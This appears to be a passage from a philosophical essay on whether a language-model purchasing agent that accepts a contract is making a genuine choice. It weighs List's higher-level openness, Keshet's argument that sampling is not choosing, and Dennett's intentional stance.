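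A mental state has causal control over an agent's action only if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose the agent accepted the contract because it judged that the low price outweighed the penalty. It would have rejected the contract without that judgment, but given the judgment, it would still have accepted if the documents had arrived in a different order. The exact pattern of bits in its memory is a poorer explanation, since many other patterns would have led to the same verdict.

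The engineer's forecast is therefore compatible with List's view. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know his preferences, but he still chooses it. It also doesn't matter on his view whether the purchasing agent has seen the copy's decision, because the openness he describes, unlike epistemic openness, doesn't disappear when the agent learns what it will do.

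List agrees that a deterministic system can be indeterministic at a higher level of description whether or not it is an agent, so higher-level openness alone can't be enough for choice. A weather forecast that leaves out most of the details allows both rain and sunshine, but we don't conclude that the weather has options. One may suspect that the openness List describes is likewise only ignorance of the details. For choice, he also requires that describing the system as an agent explain its behavior clearly better than other descriptions do. This excludes a thermostat, and also a simple chess program, which we can describe just as well as a rule that takes each position to the next.

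The engineer can predict the purchasing agent's verdict perfectly by running a copy, without describing it as an agent. But the copy's output doesn't show why the agent will accept, so to explain the verdict she still has to mention the price and the penalty. This is a good reason to think that the agent's options are not just a product of someone's ignorance, because they have a place in the best explanation even for a person who knows the outcome. It is a weaker reason to call them metaphysically open, since the past and the laws of nature still leave only one verdict possible. A deliberator may not need to settle this, since the purchasing agent can compare the price with the penalty in the same way whether List or Pereboom is right.

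### Does a language model choose at all?

The dispute about openness matters here only if the purchasing agent is making a choice. Frank Martela thinks language models can make choices. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents built on language models and concluded that they met all three conditions for free will. List offers the conditions as a test but doesn't claim that any current system passes it.

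Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not even candidates for responsible agency. He holds that responsible agents must be able to make commitments, which requires that their thoughts mean something *to them* and that they can regard their actions as their own. A person who thinks they see a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that reads 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model is like the thermometer. It calculates probabilities for the next token and picks one, and he doesn't think this is a choice just because it might have picked another.

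Keshet is right that random variation is not choice, but neither the copy case nor List's account relies on randomness. The purchasing agent accepts every time it starts from the same state with the same input, and its verdict looks like a choice because of how it responds to the price and the penalty. Keshet's case therefore depends on his claim that a model never responds to reasons *as* reasons. He applies this claim even to models that write out their reasoning and compare several answers, because he thinks they still produce tokens according to statistical patterns.

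One of his arguments for this is that training only teaches a model to predict the next token of existing text, and never uses text the model has sampled itself. That describes the first stage of training, but developers now also let models attempt tasks and reward successful attempts. A model's training therefore encodes more than regularities of language, though this doesn't prove that the model's outputs mean anything to it.

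Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them helps predict it. Keshet also replies to this view, saying that a useful way of speaking doesn't show what the system is really like. List can agree, because he treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, not as its definition. Keshet would then have to explain why that evidence is unreliable for language models but not for people. His best answer may be that models lack stable commitments. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two.

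We can test this by watching what the purchasing agent does after it accepts the contract at noon. If at one o'clock it books warehouse space and turns the rival supplier away, treating its acceptance as a reason to do both, it behaves as if it had settled the practical question. If it argues just as fluently for rejecting the contract as soon as somebody rephrases the request, Keshet's description fits it better.

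Even then, Keshet's main conclusion is that language models are not morally responsible. List also thinks that moral responsibility requires more than free will, including the ability to think about right and wrong. The purchasing agent could lack that ability and still work out whether to accept a contract.
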